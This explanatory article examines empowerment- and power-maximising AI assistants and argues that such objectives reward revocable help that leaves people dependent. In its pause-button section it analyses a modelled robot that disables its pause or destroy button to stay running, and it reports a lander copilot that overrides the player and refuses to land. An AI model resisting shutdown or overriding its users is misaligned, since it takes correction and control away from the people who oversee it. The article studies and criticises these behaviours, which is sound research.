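# AI assistants that increase human power only while they keep helping

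## What does it mean for an assistant to increase a person's power?

Most AI assistants try to produce what a person asks for. A smaller line of research instead has the assistant act so that the person can bring about more of the things they might want. Researchers call this empowering the person, and they have proposed several ways to measure it, so that a machine can compare its possible actions by how much each one widens or narrows what the person can do.

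In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give two reasons why an AI system's goal should be to increase human power itself. The first comes from welfare economics, where Amartya Sen's "capability approach" judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. The second comes from AI safety, where researchers worry that people will gradually lose control of their affairs as they hand more decisions to machines.

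### Why not find out what the person wants?

The best-known alternative is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a human and a robot who receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching the human.

In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. The robot doesn't know how the human weighs paperclips against staples. It should therefore specialise as soon as its estimate gives either product more than 5/9 of the weight. If it misreads a human who cares only about staples and makes 90 paperclips, they are worth nothing to that human.

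The set-up is attractive because a robot that is unsure of the goal has a reason to accept correction. Even *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper critical of the approach, grants this. But having the robot guess the goal causes several kinds of problems.

Timing limits how much an assistant can help. *MindZero* (2026), which trains AI systems to infer what people are trying to do, tests a helper that watches someone trying to put together two blocks of particular colours. If the helper guesses the goal late, there is little left to help with, but if it guesses early, it may go after the wrong blocks. Computation is also a limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives efficient methods that approach about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what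 the best joint plan in hindsight would have earned, and proves that doing better is computationally intractable.

A person may also have no definite goals for an assistant to guess. *The Specification Trap* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common scale, and argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Heitzig and Potham add that people's goals change and can't be determined from behaviour alone.

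*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a familiar problem with coding assistants. A programmer accepts a large block of suggested code, then spends time repairing the one part that was based on a wrong assumption. The assistant could ask first, but constant questions interrupt the work.

Increasing a person's power is an appealing way to help because the assistant doesn't have to guess the person's goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates the idea with two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key can reach more places, whether or not it leaves its room. An assistant can therefore help by handing over a key without knowing where the person wants to go.

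This approach wastes some effort, since an assistant that keeps four doors open for someone who only ever uses one didn't need to work on the other three. An assistant can also combine the two approaches. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could start without knowing the person's goals and gradually give more weight to the more likely ones.

### States, actions, policies and discounting

Both approaches describe the world using states, actions and policies. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the person is, which doors are locked and what the assistant is holding. An *action* is something an agent can do in a single step. The person and the assistant each pick an action, and their choices and chance determine the next state. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation.

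*Discounting* makes later results count for less. A discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, multiplies the value of a result once for every step it takes to arrive. With γ = 0.9, a result three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of what it would count for now. Heitzig and Potham justify discounting goals by arguing that a goal can lose relevance while a person is still working towards it.

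### Empowerment: how much a person's actions determine

The older of the two measures dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could guide any organism in any situation in *Empowerment*. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and they thought all three bring more options.

To measure options they borrowed from the theory of communication. Treat a person's action as a message and the state that follows as the signal at the other end of the line. The *mutual information* between the two is the number of bits that the signal carries, on average, about the message. *Empowerment* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

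E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the present state, A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of A.

If a panel has four buttons and each lights a different lamp, anyone who sees the lamps can tell which button the person pressed, and empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons light the same lamp, nobody can tell which one the person pressed from the lamps, and empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if every button lights one of the four lamps at random, because the person's choice doesn't affect which lamp lights.

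The 2005 definition counted only effects that reach the agent's own senses. A surgeon might notice that you can make a certain neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment under this definition. Later work on assistants, including that of Ellis and colleagues, generally uses the resulting state of the world instead, as does the formula above.

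The formula takes its maximum over the odds of the agent's possible actions. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, explain that these odds serve only to score a state, so the formula does not imply that an empowered agent acts at random. An agent might like to stand where it could jump off a cliff and still never jump. The same paper also applies the measure to other people, with the robot choosing its own actions to try to raise a human's empowerment.

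### Power: how many goals a person can reach

Empowerment doesn't take goals into account, so it counts every difference a person can make, including differences nobody cares about. Heitzig and Potham base their measure, published in August 2026, on goals.

A goal, for them, is a set of states. "The person is outdoors" covers every state in which the person is outdoors. For each goal g on a list of possible goals, they define a capability C(s, g), the discounted chance that the person would reach g from state s if they tried. The rule works one step at a time:

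- If the goal already holds, C is 1.
- If everything has ended and the goal doesn't hold, C is 0.
- Otherwise C is γ times the average value of C in the next state.

With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps has C = 0.729. If the attempt works only half the time, C is about 0.36.

A person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ [ C(s, g₁)^ζ + C(s, g₂)^ζ + … ]

with one term for each goal on the list. Leave delay aside, and four goals that the person can reach for certain give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One certain goal gives 0 bits, since there is nothing to choose. Raising 2 to the power I turns the score back into an effective number of goals.

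The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes. Another can choose between two coin tosses, one that yields outcome A or B and one that yields C or D, so they have some chance at four goals instead of two. With ζ = 1 the two people's sums are equal, because 1 + 1 = 4 × ½. With ζ = 2 the first person has 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit, and the second has 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. The second person scores lower because the coin still decides the result of whichever toss they choose.

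Heitzig and Potham show that their axioms require ζ to be greater than 1, and they argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has power log₂ k. If chance picks among the k outcomes whatever the person does, ζ = 2 makes their power exactly −log₂ k. This argument rests on tidiness, and a designer who cared more about breadth than reliability could defend a lower value.

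The table compares the two measures on small panels of buttons, with ζ = 2, no discounting, one goal per outcome, and a person who always presses the best button.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four certain outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Four buttons, one outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Two buttons, two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Two buttons, each a coin toss between two outcomes of its own | 1 | 0 |
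| Four buttons, each giving one of four outcomes at random | 0 | −2 |

The gap between empowerment and power can be far wider when a person controls things that matter to no goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case with four goals, seven switches and three time steps. A robot can make the switches work and block the way to every goal. At each step the person may then flip any one of the seven switches or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't reach any goal. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and open the way to the goals. The person can then reach any of the four for certain, which gives 2 bits of power, but empowerment drops to about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment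 would therefore make the switches work and block the goals.

The other big difference is that power allows for human error. The assistant needs a *human model*, a built-in description of how a person would act for each goal they might have. The model doesn't specify which goal the person actually has. It can include habits, social norms and mistakes, and what counts as help depends partly on those mistakes.

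Suppose each option on a menu leads to a different goal, and a person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With two options, they get what they want 90 per cent of the time, and their power is about 0.7 bits. Power peaks at about 1.3 bits with eight options. With 32, they pick correctly less than a quarter of the time, and power falls back to 0.7 bits. Empowerment, which doesn't account for mistakes, is 5 bits for the menu of 32 and keeps rising as the menu grows. By the same reasoning, an assistant will sometimes ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99, the assistant should check once before acting.

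The designer still has to use judgement. Someone has to write the list of goals, and Heitzig and Potham concede that some goals come in many more variations than others. If the list splits "have a drink" into forty flavours but keeps "leave the house" as a single item, drinking adds forty terms to the sum and leaving the house adds one. The model of the human can also be wrong, and some errors in it would make the assistant look more useful than it is.

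Partly for such reasons, the robot favours higher-scoring actions without always choosing the top one. Heitzig and Potham base the score on power combined across people and over time, with extra weight on those who have least. A measure of power will almost certainly miss something, and maximising it could ruin whatever it misses.

### The assistant's own policy is part of the calculation

Computing C requires predicting what happens next, which depends partly on what the assistant does. Heitzig and Potham therefore average over next states using the human model for the goal in question, the likely behaviour of other people, and the assistant's own policy. The person's behaviour in the calculation changes with each goal, but the assistant's policy stays fixed because the assistant doesn't know which goal the person has.

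A person's empowerment also depends on the robot's policy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the robot's actions, so the robot's behavior becomes part of how the person's actions lead to outcomes. Their figures of 9 bits and 3.7 bits are for the same starting state, and only the robot's policy differs. In a simulation by Salge and Polani, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't harm the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam.

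*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses an earlier version of the goal-counting measure. In its model, the person plans cautiously, expecting the worst action that the assistant's commitments still allow. A commitment is a restriction on the assistant's future actions that the person can rely on. The score is still based on the policy that the assistant will actually follow.

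Suppose a person is in a room whose door is too heavy for them to open, and an assistant's policy is to open it when they knock. The person knocks, the assistant opens the door, and the person walks out. This takes three steps, so with γ = 0.9 the goal of being in the corridor has C = 0.729. If the assistant's policy is instead to do nothing, C is 0, though the person, the room and the door are unchanged. C measures what the person can reach *while the assistant keeps following its current policy*, and all of it counts as the person's ability.

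## How can measured power rise when the person gains nothing lasting?

An assistant can raise a person's measured power without leaving them able to do anything new by themselves. The goal "the person is in room 7" is met whether the person or the assistant opened the door, and the sum over goals does not depend on which ones needed the assistant. The assistant therefore gets the same reward for a door it will open on request as for a door the person can open alone.

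Heitzig and Potham explicitly require that C depend only on how likely each course of events is when everyone follows the policies in the model. If the assistant stopped helping, it would be following a different policy, so what would happen then can't affect C.

### A corridor with 15 locked rooms

Suppose a person is standing in a corridor with 15 locked rooms. They might want to stay where they are or to be in any one of the rooms, which makes 16 possible goals. For now they can only stay. The assistant has time for one of two plans:

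- **Plan A:** it waits in the corridor and opens any room on request.
- **Plan B:** it cuts keys to three of the rooms and gives them to the person.

We assume that every attempt succeeds, and we ignore delay. Under plan A the person can reach all 16 goals, so their power is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Under plan B they can reach only the corridor and three rooms, so their power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An assistant that maximises power chooses A.

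Then the assistant stops helping, perhaps because it breaks down or its owner needs it elsewhere. Under plan A, the person can now only stay in the corridor, so their power is 0 bits. It would also be 0 bits if they were locked in room 7 at the time. Under plan B, they still have three keys and 2 bits of power.

| | Assisted power | Unassisted power | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: opens any room on request | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
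| Plan B: cuts keys to three rooms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

*Assisted power* is the person's power if the assistant keeps following its present policy. *Unassisted power* is their power from the same situation if the assistant does nothing from now on. The *dependence gap* is the difference between the two. A *revocable option* is a room the person can enter only while the assistant keeps helping, and a *durable option* is a room they can still enter after the help stops.

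When every option is certain, the gap depends only on how many options there are of each sort. With m durable options and n revocable ones,

gap = log₂ (m + n) − log₂ m = log₂ (1 + n/m)

Plan A has one durable option, the corridor, and 15 revocable ones, so the person can reach 16 goals while the assistant helps and only one after it stops. The gap is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, where each bit is one halving of the number of reachable goals.

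Plan B loses by a wide margin in this example, and it would still lose if the assistant had time to cut 14 keys. The person would then have 15 durable options, or about 3.9 bits, while Plan A would give 4 bits because it offers one more room.

The objective doesn't penalize cutting keys. If the assistant had time to cut three keys and also open the other 12 rooms on request, the person would have 4 bits with help and 2 bits without it. This combined plan would score the same as plan A, because the keys only open three rooms that the assistant would have opened anyway.

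Plan A would also be the right choice if the assistant were certain to keep working, because the person could use 15 rooms instead of three. But the score is the same whether the assistant lasts ten years or ten minutes.

### Other versions of the calculation

A more far-sighted assistant makes the same choice. Heitzig and Potham's robot considers the person's power at every future step as well as the present one, but it computes the later values on the assumption that it will still be following its policy. Plan A scores higher at every step, so giving the future more weight only increases its lead. In their 2025 version, the person in the model expects the worst that the assistant's commitments allow, so the assistant would first have to commit to opening the doors, but that commitment would not open them after a breakdown.

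Delay can make a difference. Suppose using a key takes two steps and asking the assistant takes three. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, plan A now gives about 3.2 bits and plan B about 1.6. Keys have a small advantage because they are quicker, and an assistant that could cut 13 keys would do so. But the advantage disappears if the assistant learns to open doors as fast as the person can.

The same fault affects empowerment. Under plan A, the person has 16 choices (ask for one of the 15 rooms, or for nothing), and each leads to a different place, which gives 4 bits of empowerment. Under plan B, they can try all 15 doors, but 12 of the attempts leave them in the corridor, so they can end up in only four places, which gives 2 bits.

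*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants with a variant of empowerment called *effective empowerment*. It measures how much the person's current action affects the state at some random later time, while the person and the robot both behave as they do now. Earlier work usually measured the most control a person could have under any behaviour of their own. The variant is easier to estimate because it uses only data from the pair's current behaviour, but those data contain no examples of the person managing after the robot has stopped.

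*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how much influence a bystander, rather than the person being helped, loses compared with a reference policy in which the assistant gives no help. In the terms used here, an assistant that gets in someone's way produces a negative gap, since that person could do more if it stopped. A large positive gap is harder to notice because the person does well as long as the help continues.

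### Why service usually beats handing things over

There are general reasons to expect an assistant to make more goals achievable by providing a service than by giving people the means to act for themselves. The corridor may therefore not be a special case, even though its numbers give plan A an advantage from the start.

If an assistant is at least as capable as a person and responds reliably to requests, serving the person lets them reach at least as many goals as giving them the means to act themselves. For example, instead of giving them the key to a room, the assistant can use it to let them in. Serving them often lets them reach more goals, because the assistant may be stronger or faster than they are, or able to read things they can't, and it can't transfer those abilities to them.

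*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to build assistants that increase human empowerment, gives the example of heavy objects blocking a hallway. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them. Du and colleagues want an assistant that clears the path, so that the person remains the one who acts. The person can also still use the cleared path after the robot has gone.

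However, a measure that includes the robot's policy gives the robot little reason to prefer clearing the path. If the robot will carry the person wherever they point, they have as much control over where they end up as they would on foot. If it can also carry them up stairs they couldn't climb, carrying scores higher than clearing the path.

Du and colleagues also draw a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so the robot gains nothing by opening more than two. The person can reach the same two places whether the robot props the doors open or stands there holding them.

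The other reason is that cutting a key or teaching someone a skill takes time and effort that the assistant could spend on something else. Suppose the assistant in the corridor had no deadline and could cut all 15 keys, one after another. The person would have 1 bit after the first key, 2 bits after the third, 3 bits after the seventh and 4 bits after the fifteenth. An assistant that opened doors instead would give them 4 bits from the beginning. Cutting keys scores lower until the last key is ready, and after that the two plans score the same, ignoring any difference in speed. Under this objective, making options durable lowers the score at first and never makes up the loss.

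### The boxes and the switches

Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot that keeps things because handing them over takes time. The robot can open a row of boxes one by one. Each box contains switches, and each switch controls a separate part of the world. A human can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in a box, and only the robot can read the rest.

The person can't open boxes and can operate only the switches the robot has handed to them. The robot can open a box, hand over a switch or operate a switch it has kept, but it can't talk. It assumes that the person might want to change anything the switches control.

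The robot opens each box, hands over the readable switches at once and keeps the rest. The person couldn't use the rest, and handing them over would delay opening the next box, which contains more switches that the person can use. If each box holds ten switches and four are readable, the person has 12 switches after three boxes and the robot has 18.

Heitzig and Potham use the example to show that a robot might gain more power than the person without seeking it. In their basic version, the robot leaves the extra switches alone because it doesn't know how the person would want them set and flipping them takes time. They then change one rule so that the next box becomes available only after the robot has flipped all the unreadable switches in the last one. With this rule, the robot flips them and changes many parts of the world without knowing whether the person would approve.

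The basic example doesn't contain the fault in plan A, because the switches the person receives are durable. The fault appears if the person can also tell the robot how they want any switch set and the robot responds quickly. Ten switches have 2¹⁰ possible settings, so if each setting is a goal, one box is worth 10 bits to the person while the robot helps. Handing over the four readable switches would leave this at 10 bits and delay the next box, so the robot keeps all ten. If it stops helping, the person has no switches, whereas in the basic example they would have had four from every box.

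Being able to take requests made the robot more helpful, but it also removed the robot's reason to hand anything over. By the same logic, a better assistant may leave people with fewer lasting gains.

Heitzig and Potham's intuition is that an assistant of this kind will teach people useful skills, but the formula only partly supports this. Teaching raises the score if the new skill lets the person do something the assistant can't do for them, or do something sooner than the assistant could. Otherwise, teaching a person to do what the assistant already does on request doesn't raise the score. They also accept that making people less dependent on the assistant would require an additional change to the objective.

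### Adding options and wearing away abilities

A large dependence gap can mean either that the assistant added options to what the person could already do, or that the person lost abilities they had before the assistant arrived.

Someone with no keys who gets plan A is an example of added options. They can reach only the corridor before the assistant arrives, 15 rooms while it is there, and only the corridor again after it leaves. Its departure may be disappointing, or worse if they have made plans that depend on those rooms, but their own abilities are intact.

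A person who already has keys to three of the 15 rooms starts with 2 bits. One assistant opens the other 12 rooms on request, and the person keeps the keys. Another opens all 15, so the person never uses the keys and eventually loses them. In both cases the person has 4 bits while the assistant is helping. When it stops, the person has 2 bits in the first case and none in the second.

| Starting point and help | Power before | Assisted | Unassisted | Gap | Lasting change |
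|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No keys; opens all rooms (plan A) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| No keys; cuts three keys (plan B) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Three keys; opens the other 12 rooms | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three keys; opens all rooms, keys lost | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

All figures are in bits. The last column is unassisted power minus the power the person had before the assistant came. The top and bottom rows have the same assisted power and the same gap, but only the person in the bottom row ends up worse off than they began. To tell the two cases apart, a designer has to know what the person could do at the start.

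Assisted power is 4 bits in three of the four rows, including the one where the person loses their keys. If the robot could take the keys away without penalty, and nothing else depended on them, taking them and leaving them would score the same. Heitzig and Potham's robot would then be equally likely to do either.

The objective can favour an assistant that lets a person's skills fade. People often need practice to keep a skill, and practice is slow. Suppose a job takes three steps with the assistant's help and six without it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the person's capability is 0.729 with help and 0.531 without it. An assistant that always helps therefore scores higher than one that sometimes lets the person do the job alone. If the skill then fades, the score doesn't fall, because the assistant's policy is to keep doing the job.

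*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, warns that people who delegate important work may lose the knowledge, resources or organisation they would need to take it back. They might keep the formal right to end the arrangement but be unable to manage without it.

### What the gap does to the pause button

A robot that predicts people will do badly without it has a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper studies this using a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, each of which the robot can enable or disable. A person can restart the paused robot by pressing the pause button again, but destruction is permanent.

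In the model, the person has a baseline power of y while the robot is active and a smaller baseline of x while it is paused or destroyed. An enabled pause button adds 1 to whichever baseline applies, and enabling both the pause and destroy buttons adds 2, because the person might want the robot to stop. The robot assumes that, whenever possible, the person will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

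Consider the pause button alone. If the robot disables it, the person has y at every step. If the robot enables it, the person has y + 1 while the robot is active and x + 1 while it is paused. Starting from an active robot, and giving later steps less weight according to the robot's discount factor γ, the share of time spent paused is pγ. The average is then

(1 − pγ)(y + 1) + pγ(x + 1) = y + 1 − pγ(y − x)

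This is more than y when pγ(y − x) is less than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive the same condition as an approximation for large x and y. The wider the gap between what the person has with the robot and without it, the less likely a pause has to be for the robot to disable the button.

They also calculate a case with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. The approximate rule allows p up to about 10 per cent, while in their simulation the robot enables the pause button if p is below about 1/11, or 9 per cent. The true limit is a little lower because the robot gives more weight to the person's loss during a pause than to an equal gain.

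The robot is less likely to enable the destroy button than the pause button because destruction is permanent. With the same numbers, the paper's approximate formulas imply that the robot enables the destroy button only if the chance of destruction is below roughly one in a thousand per step. Dependence explains only part of this limit. Even if the person's baseline were the same with and without the robot, the limit would be about one in a hundred, because a person who has destroyed the robot can no longer choose whether to pause or destroy it.

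#### Are these numbers bits or goals?

The 2026 text calls x and y "power", which the paper measures in bits, but in the formulas behind the result they seem to be numbers of goals. The formulas raise y to a negative exponent, which matches the robot's reward if y is a number of goals. If y were in bits, it would have to appear as the exponent of 2. The 2025 version of the example gives its values as numbers of goals, so the formulas may have come from there.

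If 100 and 90 are numbers of goals, the person has 6.64 bits of power with the robot and 6.49 without it, so the dependence gap is only 0.15 bits. On this reading, a very slight dependence is enough to make the robot disable its pause button if it expects to be paused a tenth of the time. If 100 and 90 were bits, the person would have 1,024 times as many goals with the robot as without it.

The condition can also be worked out in bits from the paper's definitions. One bit for the button means that it doubles the number of goals, since each old goal now comes in a version with the robot paused and a version with it running. In the simplest case, where the exponents for inequality between people and over time multiply to 1, the robot enables the pause button if

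pγ(2^gap − 1) < 1

With γ = 0.99, this gives the following limits.

| Dependence gap | The robot enables the pause button if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (plan B) | any value |
| 1 bit | any value |
| 2 bits | 34 per cent |
| 4 bits (plan A) | 6.7 per cent |
| 10 bits | 0.1 per cent |

An assistant that has cut three keys will always let the person pause it, but one that opens all 15 doors will disable the pause button if it expects to be paused more than about a fifteenth of the time. Choosing plan A therefore also gives the assistant a reason to prevent the person from stopping it.

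Penalising low power more heavily makes this worse. If the two exponents multiply to 2 instead of 1, the limit for plan A falls from 6.7 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The designer would choose a higher product to protect people from periods of helplessness, and the robot would do this by staying on.

#### Is it bad if the robot refuses to stop?

Heitzig and Potham leave this question open. Their robot disables a button only when doing so increases human power as they measure it, so they see no clear reason to call the result undesirable. Their view has some merit, since most people would want the off switch on a machine keeping a patient alive to be hard to press by accident.

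But the defence relies on the measure that is in doubt. The person in the corridor has 4 bits because the assistant will open the doors, and the assistant in effect cites those 4 bits as grounds for staying. If it had cut keys for the person instead, it would have had no such grounds. The measure also doesn't distinguish a patient who could never have managed alone from one who lost the ability because of the help.

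People can also keep an AI system running when its off switch works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of an organisation that relies on an AI system in finance, medicine or critical infrastructure. The organisation has the legal authority and physical access to turn the system off, but doing so would cause serious disruption and it has no workable alternative. The paper adds that this isn't inevitable, since organisations can keep fallback systems and staff who know how to use them.

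The two-button model treats p, the probability that the person pauses the robot, as fixed, however much the person depends on it. In practice, p would probably fall as that dependence grew. A robot that accounted for this would be more willing to leave the pause button enabled, because it would expect the person not to use it. Under plan A, the person might have a working button but depend on the robot too much to dare press it.

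## Have the assistants built so far been tested for this fault?

An experimenter could measure a dependence gap directly by letting an assistant help someone for a while, taking it away, and seeing what the person can still do. Researchers have built power-increasing assistants for grid worlds, video games and programming, and most of them did help. But the best-known experiments don't check what people can do once the assistant is gone. In two of them, people worked alone before working with the assistant, but not afterwards.

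Some of these assistants still left lasting benefits, mostly because of the tasks they were given. If a robot can help only by moving heavy blocks, the blocks stay where it put them after it stops helping, regardless of what its objective rewards.

### Control exercised through a robot

In 2017, Salge and Polani set out to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself. People can dispute what counts as "harm", so they looked for quantities that a robot could calculate without understanding language. They used the human's empowerment in place of protection and the robot's own empowerment in place of self-preservation.

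A robot's obedience corresponds to the human's control over it, which Du and colleagues describe as "human-to-agent empowerment". This measures how far the human's actions affect the robot's state. A robot that comes when called and stops when someone raises a hand scores well, while one that ignores everybody scores zero.

People can gain a lot from directing a robot. Someone who can't reach a high shelf, for example, can direct a robot that can. But if the robot breaks down, the person can no longer direct it, and this part of the score falls to zero. There is still a case for rewarding this kind of control, because people who can direct a robot can also correct it.

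Salge and Polani also object to the "kill switch" as a default safety measure, because stopping a robot can do harm. They want robots to follow guidelines that account for the situation.

### A copilot for a simulated lander

Du and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to try empowerment-based assistance successfully with real users. Calculating empowerment was too slow for that, so they used a substitute. From the current state, a program simulates several random futures and measures how far apart they end. A wide spread counts as high empowerment. The assistant's reward is then

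ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

where the constant c sets how much empowerment matters.

The first test used a grid world, where heavy blocks hem in a simulated person and the assistant can move them. In one version, the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. An assistant that maximised empowerment gave durable help in this test, and the person reached their goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that guessed between two possible goals also succeeded every time and was faster, at about 2.6 steps. But when the real goal wasn't one of the two, its success rate fell to 55 per cent, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal and left it there.

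The main study used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a craft down between two flags. Twenty people shared the controls with a copilot that couldn't see the flags. The copilot passed on the player's input unless it rated that input much worse than the best alternative. Each person practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 with each of two copilots, only one of which had the empowerment bonus in its reward. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it.

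Players also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference wasn't statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Some of the extra stability required giving players less control over the side thrusters.

The copilot had to keep helping for as long as the craft was in the air. Du and colleagues did not have the players fly alone at the end, so nobody knows whether 50 rounds with a copilot made them better or worse pilots.

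The simulated pilots give a rough idea of how much depended on the copilot:

| Simulated pilot | Landings alone | Landings with the empowerment copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats its last input | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways only | 0% | 10.8% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 9.7% |

The pilot in the bottom row does nothing, so it has no influence for the copilot to increase. The copilot landed the craft by itself about one time in ten. In every row, the extra landings would disappear if the copilot were removed. Simulated pilots like these don't learn or lose skill from lack of practice, so they can't show how a copilot would affect a person's skill.

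The substitute measure is less prone to the fault than one might expect. It simulates random thruster firings, so it gives a state no credit for skilled help the copilot might give later. This makes it closer to a measure of unassisted power than of assisted power. The copilot's help was still revocable, because a falling craft doesn't stay steady once the copilot stops helping. A better measure would not have changed this, since the task offers no way to create lasting options.

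#### The copilot that wouldn't land

Du and colleagues also report that when c is too high, the copilot overrides the player and hovers, and can prevent landing altogether. They attribute this to too much emphasis on stability. The measure probably contributes too, since a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

When the craft hovers, the copilot is protecting the player's options in a way that stops the player from using any of them. This fault is different from dependence, but the two can occur together, because a hovering player has many possible landing sites only while the copilot keeps the craft up.

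*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives an example of the same tension. A family that has a child will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to obstruct their decision to have one for that reason.

### Learning the measure from play

That paper, published in 2024, estimates effective empowerment from recorded play instead of the random simulations, which work poorly in complicated settings. One part of the system predicts later states from the current situation and both players' actions. Another makes the same prediction without using the person's action. If including the person's action makes a later state much easier to predict, that action had a lot of influence.

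Suppose a finished soup has a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the person adds an onion now, and a 10 per cent chance when the person's action is unknown. The ratio is 4, so that outcome contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Averaging these values over actions and outcomes gives the mutual information. The assistant earns more reward when this average is high, both now and later.

The paper also proves a link between this measure and what people want. Write E for the effective empowerment, J for the average reward a person earns across their possible goals, and β for how strongly they favour better actions. Then, for a long enough horizon,

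√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718. A high E therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that the pair can eventually reach any state. It also computes J with the robot following its policy, so it guarantees nothing about how the person would do alone.

The experiments used a harder version of the block world, with up to ten blocks, and *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. Higher scores in the table are better.

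| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Guessing the reward | Du and colleagues' measure | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained with the learned measure did best in all three kitchens. In Cramped Room, the other two trained assistants did worse than one that moved at random, probably because a bad helper in a narrow kitchen gets in the way.

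Part of this help would last for a while. In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. Those onions would stay in the pot if the assistant broke down. But the next dish needs more ingredients, and the assistant's main job was to carry them around the kitchen.

The random assistant is the closest comparison to having no assistant, and it gives a rough idea of how much the score depended on training. In Cramped Room, the score was 22 points lower with the random assistant than with the trained one. But the random assistant was present throughout. A test for dependence would start with the trained assistant and remove it halfway, after the human cook had arranged the work around it. The paper includes no such run and states that the method wasn't tested with real people.

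### Suggesting only the obvious code

In October 2025, Ellis and colleagues brought the idea to language models with a method called Empower. It trains a coding assistant to write the predictable part of what comes next and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. The method prepares its training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
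2. Have a language model estimate how likely each following token is. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and keep the longest stretch whose product stays above 2^(−η).
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch when it sees the code before the cut.

A higher threshold η (eta) lets the assistant make longer, less certain suggestions. With η = 0.32, the combined probability of a suggestion's tokens must stay above about 0.80. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the suggestion ends after four tokens, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81 and 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. With η = 4, the combined probability can fall to 1/16, so a suggestion with the same probability per token can be 54 tokens long. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones.

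They justify the rule by arguing that predictable code gives little information about what the program will become. A programmer who types it therefore has little influence at that moment, and the assistant might as well type it. This links the rule only loosely to empowerment, because the rule measures how predictable the text is and doesn't estimate what the programmer could do next, with or without the assistant.

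#### The study with programmers

Eighteen people each worked on one of two small Python problems. One was to simulate a player walking on a grid with lava, and the other a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

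| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for real use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
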